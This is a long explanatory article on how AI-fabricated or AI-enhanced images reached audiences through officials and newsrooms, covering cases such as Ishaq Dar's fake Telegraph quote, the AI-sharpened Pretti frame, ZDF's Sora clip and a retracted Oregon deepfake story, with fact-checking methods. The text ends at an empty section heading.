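# Why politicians and newsrooms spread AI fabrications, and how far corrections repair the damage

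## What an AI fabrication is and how one reached a parliament

An AI fabrication is an image, video, recording, quotation, document or author that AI has produced or altered and that someone presents as real. Politicians, officials and news organisations sometimes pass these fabrications on to the public, and people believe them partly because of who showed them. In Pakistan's Senate on 15 May 2025, Ishaq Dar, the country's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, quoted a front page of the British newspaper The Daily Telegraph that called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper had never printed that page. An AI image generator had apparently made the picture of it, which had been circulating on social media for five days.

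Pakistan and India had just fought for four days. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, gives the background. On 22 April an attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, killed 26 people, most of them tourists. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement. On 7 May Indian missiles struck targets in Pakistan, and Pakistan's military said it had shot down five Indian warplanes. India did not directly answer that claim at first, but a growing number of news outlets confirmed that at least some Indian aircraft had gone down. The two countries agreed a ceasefire on 10 May, the date on the invented front page. The page drew on real events, and it gave Pakistanis a favourable verdict that appeared to come from a foreign newspaper while the losses were still in dispute.

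### From social media to the Senate

Typically, someone makes a fabrication of this sort, it circulates, journalists pick it up, an official endorses it, someone corrects it, and some of its effects remain. These stages can overlap, and a case may skip one.

Nobody has publicly established who made the Telegraph page, or whether the maker meant it as propaganda or as a joke. A Pakistani barrister posted the picture on 10 May and drew more than 66,000 views, according to Daily Excelsior's agency report *Pak Foreign Minister Dar Uses 'Fake' News Report Attributed To British Daily* (2025). On 11 May, four days before the foreign minister cited the page, Ikhtiar Wali Khan, the prime minister's information coordinator for the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, shared it on Facebook.

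There is less evidence about journalists. In *Pak deputy PM quotes fake newspaper clip*, an article for the Indian site NewsMeter, Alam reports that Pakistani journalists, leaders and officials shared and cited the page. Alam names no journalist and begins by mocking Pakistan's account of the war, so the article is weak evidence of how far the Pakistani press took part.

The official report of the sitting records Dar's endorsement (Senate of Pakistan, 2025). He told senators that he had come straight from a visit to the air force at Kamra, described the air battle, and put India's losses at six jets and a drone. He then said in Urdu that the praise he was about to quote came from The Telegraph, not from him. Senators thumped their desks. Later in the speech, he said that an American periodical had called Pakistan's economic recovery a miracle, again stressing that the words were not his.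 Both times he presented a foreign publication as a disinterested source. Das (2025) noted in *Pakistan's Deputy PM Quotes Fake Article To Hail PAF*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that Pakistan's parliamentary television channel carried the speech live on YouTube.

The British charity Full Fact published a correction on 15 May, the day of the speech. By 16 May the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, BOOM and the Indian government's fact-checking unit had also called the page fake. The fact-checking desk of Geo, a Pakistani broadcaster, published its verdict in June. Soch Fact Check's debunking dates from mid-July or later, because it compares the layout with that of a genuine front page of 17 July.

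The Senate's official report still contains the quotation and the desk-thumping, with no note that the article did not exist, though a verbatim record would not be expected to include one. Dar is not among the speakers listed for the Senate of Pakistan's debate on the conflict the next day. On 16 June he addressed senators again, warning that "spreading fake content can be disastrous" and denouncing an AI-made news graphic about Pakistan's debate, according to *Dar warns against fake news, highlights Pakistan's role in Iran-Israel de-escalation*, a report from the state news agency APP. He also called a video of an Iranian general fabricated and complained that a British news outlet had picked it up, as The Week's *Video clip of Iranian general claiming Pak plans nuclear strike on Israel* (2025) reported. APP's report includes no admission about the Telegraph page, although a short agency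 story could have left one out.

The phrase has also appeared without the picture. The headline of another APP story, *Marka-e-Haq* in the Daily Times, calls the air force "undisputed king of skies". It is not known whether its writer took the words from the fake.

### How fact-checkers exposed the page

The picture was full of mistakes. Alam's list includes the misspellings "Aur Force", "preformance", "conflicft" and "Pakistaan", and a web address ending in ",cuk" instead of ".co.uk". The price was wrong for a Saturday edition, according to Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Soch Fact Check found that the aircraft in the photograph had a crooked crescent with no star in front of it where Pakistan's flag should have been.

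Errors like these give a reader grounds for suspicion, but the proof came from the newspaper. Das compared the picture with the real front page of 10 May, and neither the articles nor the photographs matched. The real headline, according to Odisha Bytes, was about a navy chief who had quit over an alleged affair. Schenk (2025), in *Fake Headline About 'Pakistan Air Force' Being 'Undisputed King Of The Skies'*, searched the Telegraph's website and Google News for the key phrases and found no such article, though Google News returned another organisation's fact-check of the image. The Telegraph then confirmed that the headline was not in its archives, as Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* (2025) reported.

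Apart from the wait for the newspaper's reply, this should take no more than a few minutes, and it requires no technical skill. A parliamentary aide could have done it between the visit to Kamra and the speech.

Software for detecting AI-made pictures was less helpful. Schenk ran the image through two commercial detectors, which gave a 19.1% and a 4% chance that AI had made it. Several tools in a university collection rated AI as at least somewhat likely, and the detector that Das used classed the picture as AI-generated. An aide who had seen only Schenk's first two scores might well have trusted the image. Detectors estimate how a picture was made, but the Senate needed to know whether a newspaper had printed an article, which an archive search can show even when a forgery has no spelling mistakes.

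### Terms

The Telegraph page was very probably an AI fabrication, though neither Full Fact nor Geo is certain that AI was used. A deepfake is an AI-made video, image or recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The page was not a deepfake, because it showed only an aeroplane and some text. In June Dar complained to the Senate of a manipulated video involving Pakistan's defence minister and Donald Trump. That video would be a deepfake if AI produced it and the men never did what it showed.

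AI enhancement starts from a real picture, such as a blurred photograph of a face that someone wants to sharpen. The software cannot recover detail the camera failed to record, so it invents plausible detail. The result becomes a fabrication when someone presents the invented detail as part of the original photograph, which they may do without meaning to deceive anyone.

A trusted intermediary is a person or organization whose word others accept for claims they cannot check themselves. Politicians, officials and newsrooms all have this role. Amplification means passing a claim on to a larger audience, whether or not one says it is true. Dar amplified the headline and endorsed it. The Indian newspapers that reported his mistake also amplified the headline, but said it was false.

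A warning tells people, before or as they see the material, that it is or may be fake, while a correction tells them afterwards that it was false. One article can do both. Full Fact's page corrected readers who had already seen the picture on social media and warned those who had not.

Intermediaries also differ in how they come to pass on a fake. A deceived intermediary has made the checks that the position calls for, but they did not catch the fabrication. A careless one also believes the claim but has skipped the checks. A knowing one presents the claim as real despite knowing that it is false. Better forensic tools may help someone whom a good forgery would otherwise deceive, and carelessness calls for a checking routine that people actually follow, but neither would stop someone who knowingly passes on a fake.

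India's government put Dar in the worst of these classes. Its fact-checking unit wrote that Pakistan had "intentionally lent official weight to a piece of digital deception", in a post reproduced by Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site. The unit speaks for a government that had been at war with Pakistan a week earlier, and its post contains no evidence about what Dar knew. It is unclear whether he had seen the picture, with its garbled text, or had only read a line in his notes. Carelessness fits the known facts best. The picture had been public for five days and was easy to check, since Pakistan's high commission in London could have bought a copy of the paper. A minister who meant to lie would probably have chosen something harder to disprove, though some politicians do not much mind being caught.

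### Why people rely on others' word

Senators could not do their jobs if they believed only what they had verified themselves, and neither could anyone else. No senator had watched the air battle or inspected the wreckage. They learned about it from the air force, ministers and the press, who in turn depended on pilots, radar operators and one another. Most of what anybody knows about medicine, distant countries or last year's inflation also comes from other people. Checking takes time, access and skill, so people do better when they divide the work.

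Dar's own speech contains an example of the arrangement working. India had accused Pakistan of attacking fifteen military sites, and Dar told senators that he had urged foreign governments to check for themselves: "In this digital world incidents like these leave marks and dots." He said that one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council confirmed a day later that Pakistan had attacked nothing in India up to that point. A government with satellites can check such a claim, but the senators had to rely on Dar's account of what a country he did not name had confirmed. If his account was accurate, they were right to accept it, because someone had checked the claim.

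Suppose a hundred striking items reach an official in a week and half of them are fake. If the official checks them, passes on all fifty genuine items and misses one fake in ten, the public receives fifty-five items, about 91% of them genuine. If the official passes on everything, 50% are genuine, the same share as before, so the endorsement carries no information. The official sounds the same in both cases, so listeners who learned to trust an official who checked have no easy way to notice when the checking stops.

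Chains of intermediaries make this harder to see. By 15 May, a barrister, a provincial information coordinator and, if Alam is right, a number of journalists had shared the Telegraph headline. Each new sharer could take the earlier ones as a sign that the page was genuine. But their agreement was only as reliable as the checking they had done, and one search of the Telegraph's website would have been better evidence than all their shares combined. Relying on other people is reasonable as long as some of them do that search and those who find a mistake can alert the rest.

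### What a correction might repair

When the checks fail, a correction has to repair at least three things, and repairing one does not guarantee that it will repair the others.

The most obvious is belief in the claim. Full Fact and Dawn showed that the Telegraph had not called the Pakistan Air Force the king of the skies. They did not show that the air force had fought badly, so a Pakistani could fully accept the correction and still think, on other evidence, that it had won. The correction would still have worked, unless the invented headline kept influencing people's judgement after they knew it was invented, a tendency psychologists call the continued influence effect.

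A fabrication can also lower people's opinion of the person it depicts. The Telegraph page did little harm of this kind because it flattered its subject, but this is the main harm when a deepfake shows a candidate taking a bribe. Viewers may accept that the video is fake and still like the candidate less than before. That may matter more to the candidate than whether viewers remember the facts correctly.

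A fabrication can also damage trust in the outlet, meaning people's readiness to believe the next thing they hear from whoever passed it on, whether a newsroom or a minister. Fully restoring that trust would not be desirable. Someone who learned that Dar had quoted a non-existent article should be slower to accept his next press quotation, and might reasonably think better of Dawn for contradicting its own country's foreign minister within a week of a war. Doubt becomes harmful when it spreads to sources that did nothing wrong, such as the Telegraph, or helps politicians dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. When an outlet corrects its own mistake, it also alerts readers who might not have noticed it, so the correction may reduce their trust in the outlet even as it repairs their beliefs.

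## Why politicians and their staff pass on fabricated images

Federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. Four days later Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Democrat in the US Senate, showed senators a picture of the killing in which one of the agents had no head. Someone had used AI to sharpen a blurred frame of real video, and Durbin's staff had not noticed. The picture apparently appeared again at a House of Representatives hearing on 10 February. Unlike the Telegraph page that Ishaq Dar quoted, which described an article that never existed, this picture showed a killing that people had already watched on video, which made it easier to accept.

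### The frame and its sharpened copy

In *Fact Check*, an article for the American site Lead Stories, Sarah Thompson (2026) traced the picture to a bystander's video. She used an apparently unenhanced copy that Drop Site News had posted on the day of the shooting. At 1 minute 3 seconds, the video shows agents around Pretti, but a close-up of that moment is dark and smeared, while the AI version is crisp. When she laid one over the other, she found that the agent kneeling beside Pretti has no head or hands in the AI version. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding band, appears where his head should be, and a boot has become a lump of ice.

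The picture was circulating by 25 January. Briceño (2026) noted in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, a PolitiFact fact-check, that a rifle in the picture was partly sunk into the ground and that the asphalt lacked the dirt and snow visible in the videos. She also uploaded the picture to Gemini, Google's AI tool, and found the invisible watermark that Gemini adds to images it makes or edits.

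The most important change, though less obvious than the missing head, was to the object in Pretti's right hand, which resembles a handgun in the sharpened picture. The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun. Videos show that he was holding a phone, and that an agent took a gun from his belt before the shooting. Raymond Thomas, a retired US general, shared the picture without a caption in response to statements about the shooting by two senior Trump administration officials. *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* (Roley, 2026), a fact-check for the news agency AFP, found that some people used the picture to condemn the agents and others used it as proof that Pretti was drawing a weapon.

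### How enhancement invents detail

Suppose a camera merges a block of sixteen points into a single dot and records only their average brightness. The block might have been evenly grey, half black and half white, or finely striped. All of these give the same dot, so no calculation on that dot can recover the original pattern. Software can sometimes recover real detail by combining many frames of a video, because each frame catches the scene slightly differently, but it can't do this with a single screenshot.

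AI enhancement fills in missing detail with a guess. The software is trained on huge numbers of sharp pictures, and it draws something that fits both the blur and the patterns in those pictures. A general image generator such as Gemini may redraw the whole picture, including parts that were already clear enough. It does not mark which details came from the camera and which it added. In the Pretti frame, the software probably treated the smear around the kneeling man's head as part of the standing agent's hand and drew a clear hand there, which left no room for the head.

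An AI tool's guess at missing detail is most dangerous when the original image shows the least. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January, people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to remove the agent's mask in pictures from the scene. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR (2026) that an enhanced face may be clear but "devoid of reality" for the purpose of identifying someone. The mask completely hid the agent's lower face, so Grok had to make that part up. *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026), a later article in The Minnesota Star Tribune, reports that the newspaper had identified the agent and that his face did not match the AI picture. By then, people online had accused the wrong man.

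In *Fact Check*, another Lead Stories article, Duke (2026) examined a video that a social media post called "AI enhanced". It appeared to show Pretti's gun going off in an agent's hand, with a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks from the pavement. Duke concluded that the video should have been labelled "AI-generated". A real misfire might have helped to explain why the agents opened fire, so the invented flash was directly relevant to who was to blame.

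The words people use for AI editing make it sound harmless. "Sharpen" and "enhance" suggest only bringing a picture into focus, so people who would never post a fabricated picture may happily post one that has been "sharpened". A reporter for The Free Press admitted that she had "sharpened" a photograph of a campaign event with ChatGPT (The A.V. Club, *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*).

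### Why a real event disarms suspicion

Someone who doubts a picture usually starts by checking whether the event took place. That was enough for the Telegraph page, because a search for the article found nothing. The same check is misleading for the Pretti picture, because the shooting did happen. Roley's reverse image search led to authentic footage that the picture strongly resembled, which a hurried aide could take as confirmation. The useful test was to find the frame in the video and see whether the details matched.

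Farid told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the picture was more nuanced than many AI images because it mixed something real with invented elements. The newspaper also described objecting as socially risky, because a friend who is told that the picture is fake may hear a defence of the agents instead of a comment about the picture. Colleagues in a political office mostly agree about the event, so they have even less reason to object. This is an inference, since nobody has published an account of what was said in Durbin's office.

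### From the Senate to the House

Durbin told senators that the photograph was graphic but "necessary to appreciate the horror of that moment", according to Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. In the same speech, he accused the administration of telling Americans not to believe their eyes, according to his office's account in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*. He then posted a video of the speech on X, where several users demanded an apology.

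On 30 January Durbin's spokesperson told AFP that the office had used a photo that "had been widely circulated online", that staff had learned only afterwards that it was "slightly edited", and that they regretted the mistake (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026). The admission was prompt, but "slightly" understated the changes. The software had removed a man's head and obscured the object in Pretti's hand, the one detail on which the government's story depended. Durbin was attacking that story, and the genuine footage would have served him better.

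Eleven days after the admission, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, opened his party's side of a hearing by attacking the department's conduct. The Federalist and The Post Millennial, both hostile to Thompson's party, reported that the image of the headless agent was on display while he spoke. WCBM, a Maryland radio station, gave a less partisan account in *Democrat appears to use AI-generated photo of Alex Pretti's death during hearing*, which credits the Associated Press as a contributor. It describes the missing head and says the picture accompanied Thompson's criticism of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. The transcript in CQ Congressional Transcripts' *House Homeland Security Committee Holds Hearing on ICE-Customs-Citizenship and Immigration* (2026) confirms the words WCBM quoted, but Thompson did not mention a picture in his opening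 statement, so the display is likely but not certain. The Federalist's *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE* (2026) attributed the display to "an apparent staffer", and neither WCBM nor The Post Millennial's *Bennie Thompson appears to display AI-gen image of Alex Pretti shooting* reported any explanation from Thompson's office.

### What might explain it

The best-supported cause is that staff take pictures from social media, where a file arrives without its source. Durbin's office gave this explanation, and although the statement protected the senator by blaming his staff, nothing in the record contradicts it. The cable channel MS NOW gave a similar explanation for airing an altered portrait of Pretti, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). This cannot explain every case, because politicians also get into trouble with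 pictures of their own lives. In November 2026 Representative Ro Khanna was mocked for a weekend over a picture of himself watching football with his father, which Raw Story's *Dem 2028 hopeful slapped with brutal online pile-on* (2026) called an AI picture.

The staff may also have taken the picture's popularity as proof that it was real. Their spokesperson used the phrase "widely circulated online" as part of the excuse, though it may only describe where they found the file. NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality* reported that the picture drew over nine million views on X even though users had attached a note saying that AI had enhanced it. Like the shares of the Telegraph page, those views added no evidence that it was real. The bystander videos did corroborate one another, because different people had filmed the same event from different angles.

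Political agreement is a plausible reason for staff to miss a fake, but it is hard to test on one case. Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, an education charity, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that bias can make people "under-scrutinize things we want to believe". The picture suited Durbin's argument and also seemed to suit people who thought Pretti had been armed, and both used it. But a senator's staff would choose a picture that suited the senator's argument whether or not they had checked it, so their choice does not show that agreement made them check less carefully. A proper test would give the same staff some fakes that support their views and some that contradict them, and compare how often they caught each kind.

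Speed may explain the first wave of posts, when a sharp picture had an obvious advantage over blurry video, but it explains the later cases less well. PolitiFact's verdict had been public for a day when Durbin spoke. The House hearing took place seventeen days after the shooting, and the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, described it as "long planned". Thompson's staff had time to prepare a written statement and a video clip, and a search for the picture would have turned up reports of Durbin's embarrassment. Workload, as distinct from the reward for being first, may still have mattered, since a busy office can neglect a check for weeks. Slowing down would not fix that unless somebody had the job of checking.

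The remaining explanation is that some people may not much care whether a picture is real. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who pay it no attention. Their posts can look identical, so their reactions to being corrected are better evidence of which they are. Durbin's office expressed regret. Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, had called the Pretti picture a "deeply troubling image". When someone pointed out that AI had made it, she replied, "Words matter. Like the difference between photo and image", as Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) recorded. She defended her wording but didn't address the picture's accuracy.

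### The Hurricane Helene picture

A Republican case from 2024 is clearer evidence of indifference. Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in late September and killed more than 200 people. In the following days, critics of the Biden administration's response shared a picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy. AI had generated the whole scene, so there was no original image to compare it with.

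On 3 October Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted the picture on X and wrote that it was seared into her mind. When other users told her it was AI-generated, she answered, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." She said she would leave it up because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain" that people were living through. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, also shared the picture and later deleted his post.

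Kremer's defence has some merit, because people were suffering whether or not this girl existed. A charity could honestly make the same point with a drawing of a child in a flood, since a drawing isn't presented as evidence. But Kremer first presented the picture as a photograph. Viewers who took it for one would have believed that a specific child had been abandoned, and some may have drawn conclusions about the rescue effort from that. The fact that other people were suffering does not make up for misleading viewers.

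Her reply shows only what she thought after the correction. She may well have first posted the picture out of carelessness and become indifferent when the alternative was to admit a mistake in public. Someone can come to stand by a fabrication knowingly in this way without ever having planned to deceive. Durbin's office did not use the same defence, although his picture was much closer to a real event.

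### Politicians' sharing in larger samples

A handful of cases cannot show which politicians are most likely to share fabricated images. Three studies of Twitter (now X) offer better evidence, although they measured links and statements rather than AI images.

Lasser and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, collected tweets by national legislators in the United States, Britain and Germany from 2016 to 2022. They checked the linked websites against ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 on journalistic practice, and counted sites scoring below 60 as untrustworthy. Among Republicans in Congress, the share of links to untrustworthy sites more than doubled over the period, to about one in twenty, while Democrats' share stayed far lower. The gaps between left and right in Britain and Germany were smaller and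 fairly stable.

In *When Do Parties Lie?*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) extended the comparison to 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries over six years. They too used ratings of the linked sources, and tested which features of a party predicted links to unreliable ones. Radical-right populism was the strongest predictor. Neither right-wing politics nor populism alone predicted such links.

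These results suggest that political agreement is not a complete explanation. Politicians of every party like news that favours their side, so if nothing else differed, the rates should be similar across parties. Törnberg and Chueri think the difference is strategic, because radical-right populists gain from undermining the press and other established institutions. Supply could also matter. If the media sympathetic to one party include more unreliable sites, its members will link to such sites more often, even if they are as careful as their opponents.

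In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) used fact-checkers' verdicts on statements, rather than ratings of websites, to give 816 public figures and organisations falsity scores. They then gave ordinary users exposure scores based on which of these accounts they followed. Users who followed less truthful figures shared lower-quality news, and conservatives tended to have higher exposure scores. This is a correlation, so untruthful politicians may mislead their followers, or people who like unreliable news may seek out such politicians. Fact-checkers often choose statements because they look doubtful, so a falsity score doesn't measure what share of a person's statements are false.

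Website ratings can also mislead, because an unreliable site can publish a true story and a good one can publish a fake. Some American conservatives also accuse NewsGuard of bias. Despite its title, *When Do Parties Lie?* does not measure whether politicians believed the articles they linked to. The data end in 2022, before realistic image generators became common, so they are best read as evidence of earlier checking habits. The rates differ between parties, but they don't guarantee that any particular office will avoid fakes, as the two Democratic displays of the Pretti picture demonstrate.

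### When the campaign knows

Some cases are deliberate, not careless. On 22 January 2026 Noem's account posted a photograph of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest in Minnesota. Minutes later the White House account posted a version in which she was crying. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that video of the arrest showed no tears, and Fortune (2026) described the altered picture as realistic. Durbin's staff could have avoided their mistake by comparing images, but that check would not have helped here, because the government had already published the original and somebody had changed it on purpose.

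Campaigns also commission AI material, knowing how it was made. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the US midterm campaigns. More than 70% of them, or at least 155, did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's October article "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads".

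The figure counts missing labels rather than attempts to deceive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, and a generated wheat field behind a slogan misleads nobody about anything important. Others made deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never delivered. A disclosure rule applies equally to both uses, although only the deepfakes show real people saying things they never said.

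Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of sharer they are dealing with. In September 2026 Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative in Arizona, said that images of "Demócratas por Biggs", a campaign supporting the Republican candidate for governor, were fake (Rummel and Barchenger, 2026, *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*). Her statement alone does not show whether the campaign made the images or passed on a supporter's work.

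## How fabricated pictures get past news editors

On 15 February 2026 the German public broadcaster ZDF showed an AI-generated video in *heute journal*, its main evening news programme. The clip still carried the visible watermark of Sora, the OpenAI video generator used to make it. Unlike Senator Durbin's office, which may have had nobody whose job was to check pictures, ZDF had editors who approved reports before broadcast and a written rule against AI images in the news, but neither kept the clip off the air.

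### Two versions of one report

The report, by ZDF's chief New York correspondent Nicola Albrecht, described raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the fear they caused among children. ZDF's *Mittagsmagazin* broadcast a slightly longer version on Friday 13 February, and nobody has disputed its pictures. Albrecht then adapted the report for Sunday's *heute journal* and added "two video scenes from the internet", according to ZDF's account in heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*.

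In the Sora clip, one of the added scenes, ICE officers appear to separate a mother from her children while the narrator says, "They take children away from their parents." *ZDF*, an earlier article on the same German technology site, heise online, lists other signs that the clip was fake, including blurred details, an invented official crest, a generic uniform and an officer with an uncovered face.

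The other scene was real but had nothing to do with ICE. It showed a police officer in Florida leading away a teenager who had threatened a school shooting in 2022.

The presenter, Dunja Hayali, introduced the report by saying that many videos of ICE operations were circulating online. "Not all of them are real, but very many are," she said. Viewers could reasonably have concluded that ZDF had already separated the real videos from the fakes.

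### Why ZDF's checks did not stop the clips

Briegleb's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach* quotes ZDF's internal rules, which ban AI-generated images and videos of people, events or political contexts from news. The only exception is for reports about AI fakes, according to *ZDF Apologizes On Air for AI Clip and Misdated Video*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle. So the Sora clip would have broken the rules even with a label. But the ban works only if somebody asks how each image was made, and it did not cover the Florida clip.

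The obvious time to check the clips was when someone took them from the internet. The watermark on the Sora clip showed that it was AI-generated. Nothing in the Florida clip looked wrong, so only a search for where and when it was filmed would have exposed it. Fox News made the same kind of mistake in September 2025, when a segment on protests at an ICE building in Portland, Oregon, included a clip from July 2020. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that Fox News took at least two weeks to add a note that the video mixed footage from both years.

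By Sunday the report had already aired once, on *Mittagsmagazin*, without trouble. Editors who knew this may have treated the new version as a shortened copy of something their colleagues had approved. This is a guess, but the risk in re-editing is real, because the earlier approval covered only the pictures in the earlier version.

The *heute journal* editors made the last check when they approved the report, and ZDF said they should have noticed the AI sequence. It did not identify them or say what they were supposed to look for. An editor listening for errors in the script and watching the running time can easily overlook a small logo. ZDF also said that Hayali did not know about the mistakes, so her remark about real and fake videos was not based on any check of her own.

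ZDF also had a recent warning. The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* noted that in January, AFP's fact-checkers found that a picture ZDF had carried was AI-generated. The picture supposedly showed the former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro after US soldiers captured him.

### The changing explanation

On the Monday after the broadcast, ZDF blamed a "technical error", saying that the AI images should have had a label, which had gone missing when the report was transferred. A spokesperson added that the report showed how real and AI-generated images create a climate of fear. However, the report did not discuss fake images. When ZDF put the programme back online, it had removed both clips rather than restoring the supposedly missing label, and it explained in a caption only that it had changed the video "for editorial reasons".

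On Tuesday Anne Gellinek, ZDF's news director, apologised on air, and the broadcaster acknowledged that the Florida clip was from 2022. On Wednesday it blamed the author for not taking enough care and the editors for not reviewing the report adequately. On Friday it recalled Albrecht from New York with immediate effect. Brussels Signal's *German state broadcaster recalls US correspondent over AI clip of ICE arrest* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying she was "dismissed", but heise online and AFP say she was recalled from her post.

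ZDF's explanations imply different failures. If a label really went missing, someone at ZDF had seen the watermark, knew that AI had made the clip, and thought a label would make it acceptable. That person either did not know the rule or ignored it. If the cause was a lack of care, perhaps nobody noticed the watermark. Training on the rule might prevent the first failure, but preventing the second requires someone to check where the pictures came from. ZDF has not publicly clarified which happened.

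ZDF also hasn't explained why a correspondent with a sound report on Friday would put worse pictures in it by Sunday, or who wanted the change. Briegleb suspects that the *heute journal* editors altered the report themselves because the real footage was not emotional enough, but he has no direct evidence and ZDF's account contradicts him. However, ZDF named the correspondent it held responsible and not the editors who approved the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it divided the blame fairly.

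### The altered portrait of Alex Pretti

MS NOW, the American cable channel formerly called MSNBC, had far less reason to suspect the picture it used in January. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti, the channel aired an AI-altered version of his official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked. Someone probably altered the portrait to improve its quality, because the available copy was a poor-looking photograph of a photograph.

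The AI model gave Pretti broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less prominent nose, PetaPixel reported. It also turned the embroidered lettering on his medical scrubs into nonsense. MS NOW told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realising that anyone had edited it. The Daily Mail and International Business Times ran the same version. That fits MS NOW's account better than the suggestion, made by the podcaster Joe Rogan and others, that the channel had altered the portrait to make Pretti more handsome.

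The portrait showed the right man, so an editor who checked only his identity would have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the editor had to ask whether the picture was the department's own photograph or someone else's version of it, which few people would think to ask about an ordinary staff portrait.

### The flag in Oregon

In October 2026 several American newsrooms got a story wrong while trying to expose a fake. Nafisa Fai, a Somali-born commissioner in Washington County, Oregon, was running for chair of the county's board, and later won. On 10 October she spoke at a community event in Minneapolis. Five days later End Wokeness, an X account with 3.9 million followers, posted a 26-second clip of her speaking in front of an upside-down American flag.

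The Oregon Journalism Project interviewed Fai the next day. A supporter of her campaign then provided another video, in which the flag was the right way up. On 19 October the project published *Deepfake of Washington County, Oregon, Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide*, which called the End Wokeness clip a deepfake. The story included a frame from the supporter's video, with a caption calling it "an actual screenshot".

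After readers questioned the conflicting pictures, the organisation obtained new images showing that the flag had been upside down after all, and it withdrew the story on 20 October (Oregon Journalism Project, *Editor's Note, October 20*). The viral clip had come from Somali TV Minnesota, which recorded and broadcast the event (The Daily Chronicle, 2026, *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart*; Gibbs, 2026, *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*).

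By then other outlets had repeated the mistake. Lookout Eugene-Springfield, also in Oregon, had published the story on 20 October and had to retract it too, in an *Editor’s note* (2026). Axios, a national news company with a Portland edition, had reported that a "doctored video" of Fai had gone viral, and had illustrated its report with images of the flag the right way up. It withdrew the report and indicated that the images had come from the Oregon Journalism Project, according to *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (Slager, 2026), a hostile opinion piece for the media site Mediaite.

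The supporter's picture has not been shown to be an AI image, though Slager calls it one. The Oregon Journalism Project's retraction does not mention AI, and The Daily Chronicle calls the picture only "manipulated". Ordinary photo-editing software can easily turn a flag over. It is also unclear who altered the picture. The original story credited it to Fai, and the retraction credited it to a campaign supporter. In an interview with Your Oregon News that Gibbs cites, Fai denied sending an altered image.

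The reporter looked for confirmation. Hoodo Mohamed, who had attended the event, said that the flag was the right way up and that there were about a hundred flags, including some on every table. With that many flags, an attendee could easily be wrong about the one behind the speaker. Fai did not recall checking it. The video came from her side as well, so none of this evidence was independent of the campaign. Somali TV's recording was independent and would have shown whether the flag was the right way up.

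End Wokeness's reputation probably made the deepfake theory more believable. According to the story, The Washington Post and others had identified the account as a source of false claims about Haitian immigrants eating pets. A record like that is a good reason to check a clip, but it can't show whether the clip is fake. The outcome resembled the liar's dividend in that newsrooms dismissed genuine footage as fabricated, but they apparently believed what they wrote.

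### What the picture was for

How much a false picture damages a story depends on how the story uses it. ZDF used the Sora clip to illustrate the claim that ICE takes children from their parents. The claim didn't depend on the clip, so ZDF could replace the clip and keep the narration. But the clip still misled viewers, who thought they were watching a real family being separated, and it probably made the report more upsetting than the real footage had made it.

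MS NOW used the portrait to show viewers that Pretti was the man who had died, and its reporting on the shooting did not depend on the details of his face. But a more attractive portrait may make viewers more sympathetic to him, and it gave people who already distrusted the channel a real alteration to complain about.

The Oregon Journalism Project and Axios used the flag picture as evidence that someone had doctored the viral clip. Without it, they had only the word of Fai and Mohamed, so both outlets had to withdraw their whole stories. They had also wronged whoever made the clip by accusing them of forging it.

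For the same reason, a label would have helped in only some of these cases. If the Sora clip had been labelled "AI-generated", viewers would have known that the family was not real, although ZDF's rules would still have barred the clip. A note that AI had altered Pretti's portrait would have been accurate, but it would have been odd to use the altered version when the original was available. No label could have made the flag picture usable, because a picture known to be altered cannot show which way up a flag was hanging.

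### How newsrooms inherit unchecked pictures

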